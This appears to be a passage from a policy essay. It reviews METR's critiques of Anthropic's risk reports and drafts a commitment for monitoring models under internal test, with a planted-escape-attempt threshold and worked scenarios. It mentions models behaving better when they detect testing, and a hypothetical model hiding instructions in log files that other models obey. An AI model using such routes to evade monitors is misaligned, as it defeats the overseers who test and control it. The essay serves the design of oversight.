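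Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* covers other admissions, including a case where agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. It also includes a former sceptic's view that the reports reveal information Anthropic didn't have to disclose. That seems right, and it is the best argument for this kind of document, because a framework that only lists thresholds can remain accurate while the safeguards behind it fail.

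### What METR found in the evidence

Outside reviewers have been less impressed by the reasoning. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found several weaknesses in the analysis. It mainly disagreed about whether the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual. In May, METR (2026) found that the first Risk Report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes to the public report in response, and METR published an updated review alongside the original.

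The most detailed verdict on misalignment came in October from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they based this more on the models' limited capabilities than on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

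The basis for a safety argument affects how long its conclusion lasts. If a model is considered safe because it can't carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed, the argument no longer holds when a more capable model arrives. An argument based on good monitoring could carry over to the next model if the monitoring still works. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that dangerous abilities could change suddenly as models grow, so the company knows that its argument may not hold for long. The policy should say what happens when the argument no longer holds. The European Code already requires companies to name the conditions that would undermine their safety arguments.

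Anthropic's 2024 policy required stronger safeguards in case of doubt, but the 2026 policy requires no action if the evidence is found to be inadequate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can accept the criticism and carry on. METR's criticism may still influence staff, investors and lawmakers by affecting Anthropic's reputation, but arguments about the sensitivity of a test have little effect on reputation.

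Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although the company made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. A review that a company can veto is more informative when it is critical than when it is favourable, because readers never learn about the ones the company vetoed.

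Access has since improved. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would give six METR staff nearly the same internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team and could not veto publication of their risk analysis. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

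That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies rarely make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a good score may only show that training taught the model to do well on the test. If Cotra is right, a commitment shouldn't promise that an auditor will verify that a model is safe, but it can promise narrower checks that people already know how to do, such as testing whether a monitor catches planted escape attempts.

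### A commitment on testing models inside the company

The following draft covers only the internal testing of models before release, where OpenAI's July 2026 breach began. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Aim | A model under test must not affect people, computer systems or other models outside the test, unless someone outside the testing team has approved that effect in advance. |
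| Present safeguards | Tests run on machines with no route to the internet. A separate monitor reads every run in which the model uses tools, and can stop it. |
| Trigger | If a model has an unapproved outside effect, whatever the cause, all tests of that kind stop the same day. If anyone presents credible evidence of a route that the safeguards don't cover, the company has ten working days to show that they do cover it or stop the tests that are exposed to it. |
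| Review date | 1 January and 1 July. Two people who don't run the tests spend ten days looking for unlisted routes. If a review is over 30 days late, the company tests no model more capable than those the last review covered. |
| Evidence required | The monitor must catch at least 177 of 181 planted escape attempts, using methods its builders haven't seen. The company publishes the result of every attempt at this test, including failures. |
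| Rule for loosening | The head of testing may add a safeguard at once, or replace one if the replacement passes the same test. Anything else is loosening. It requires published evidence that the danger has fallen, and approval from an outside reviewer whom the managers can't dismiss. Any exception ends after 60 days. |

The figure of 177 out of 181 comes from a standard calculation. A monitor that catches only 95% of attempts would pass about 5% of the time, so passing is good evidence that the true rate is higher. A monitor that catches 99% would pass about 96% of the time. A shorter test that required 59 out of 59 would be just as hard for the weaker monitor to pass, but the better one would fail it almost half the time. Publishing every test run matters because the 95% monitor would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

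Suppose the company adopts this on 1 January 2027. On 10 March, outside researchers show that a model under test can hide instructions in its log files, and that other models follow those instructions when they summarize the logs. The present safeguards would not stop this, because the model never uses the internet and the monitor looks for attempts to break into other systems. If the company relies only on scheduled reviews, it might not deal with the problem until 1 July, 113 days later.

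The aim covers the new route because the models that read the logs are outside the test. The company now has until 24 March to show that its safeguards block the route. Its testers hide instructions in 181 logs and the monitor catches 60 of them, so tests whose logs go to other models have to stop. The head of testing can fix this quickly by having people or simple software summarize the logs, which counts as adding a safeguard and needs no outside approval. Tests can then resume, and the July review can look for similar routes.

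The word "credible" is the weak point, because an AI company could dispute the researchers' method and ask for more study, as TEPCO did. The draft limits the delay to ten days once the company accepts the evidence as credible, but doesn't say who decides whether it is. Letting the outside reviewer decide would fix this, but would cause more interruptions from claims that turn out to be wrong. The draft also doesn't address an employee who copies a model under test and misuses it. The reviewers might notice that gap during their ten days, but closing it would take a separate commitment.

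Suppose that in September managers want to use the monitor less. It adds 20% to the computing cost of testing, about what OpenAI estimated for its own monitoring, and a competitor doesn't use one. They first propose to monitor one run in five. Even if the monitor catches 99% of the attempts in the runs it checks, it would catch only about 36 of 181. The proposal fails the test, so it counts as loosening. Neither the monitor's cost nor the competitor's choice is evidence that the danger has fallen.

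They come back with a cheap program that scans every run and passes 2% of them to the full monitor, much as Anthropic did when it searched its transcripts. If the scan costs a twentieth as much as full monitoring, the total falls to 7% of the present cost, and the extra cost of testing drops from 20% to 1.4%. If the combination catches 177 of 181 planted attempts, the head of testing can adopt it without asking anyone. The commitment still protects its aim, and the company saves most of the money. If the rule had named the original monitor, the managers would have had to either pay for it indefinitely or break a promise.

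Their last argument is that the monitor has detected no escape attempts in 100,000 runs. This is evidence about the danger, so the outside reviewer has to consider it. By a common rule of thumb, no attempts in 100,000 runs means the true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. A company that does a million runs a year could still face up to 30 attempts in that time. The result also covers only the models in those runs, and only attempts the monitor could recognize. The reviewer might allow lighter monitoring of those older models for 60 days, but would have no basis for extending it to the next model.

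If the managers lose this argument too, they can ask the board to amend the commitment. The rule for loosening the commitment should therefore also apply to changes to the rule itself. The board could still repeal the whole policy, since no voluntary promise can prevent that. But if the commitment were part of the company's legal framework, California's law would require the company to justify the change.
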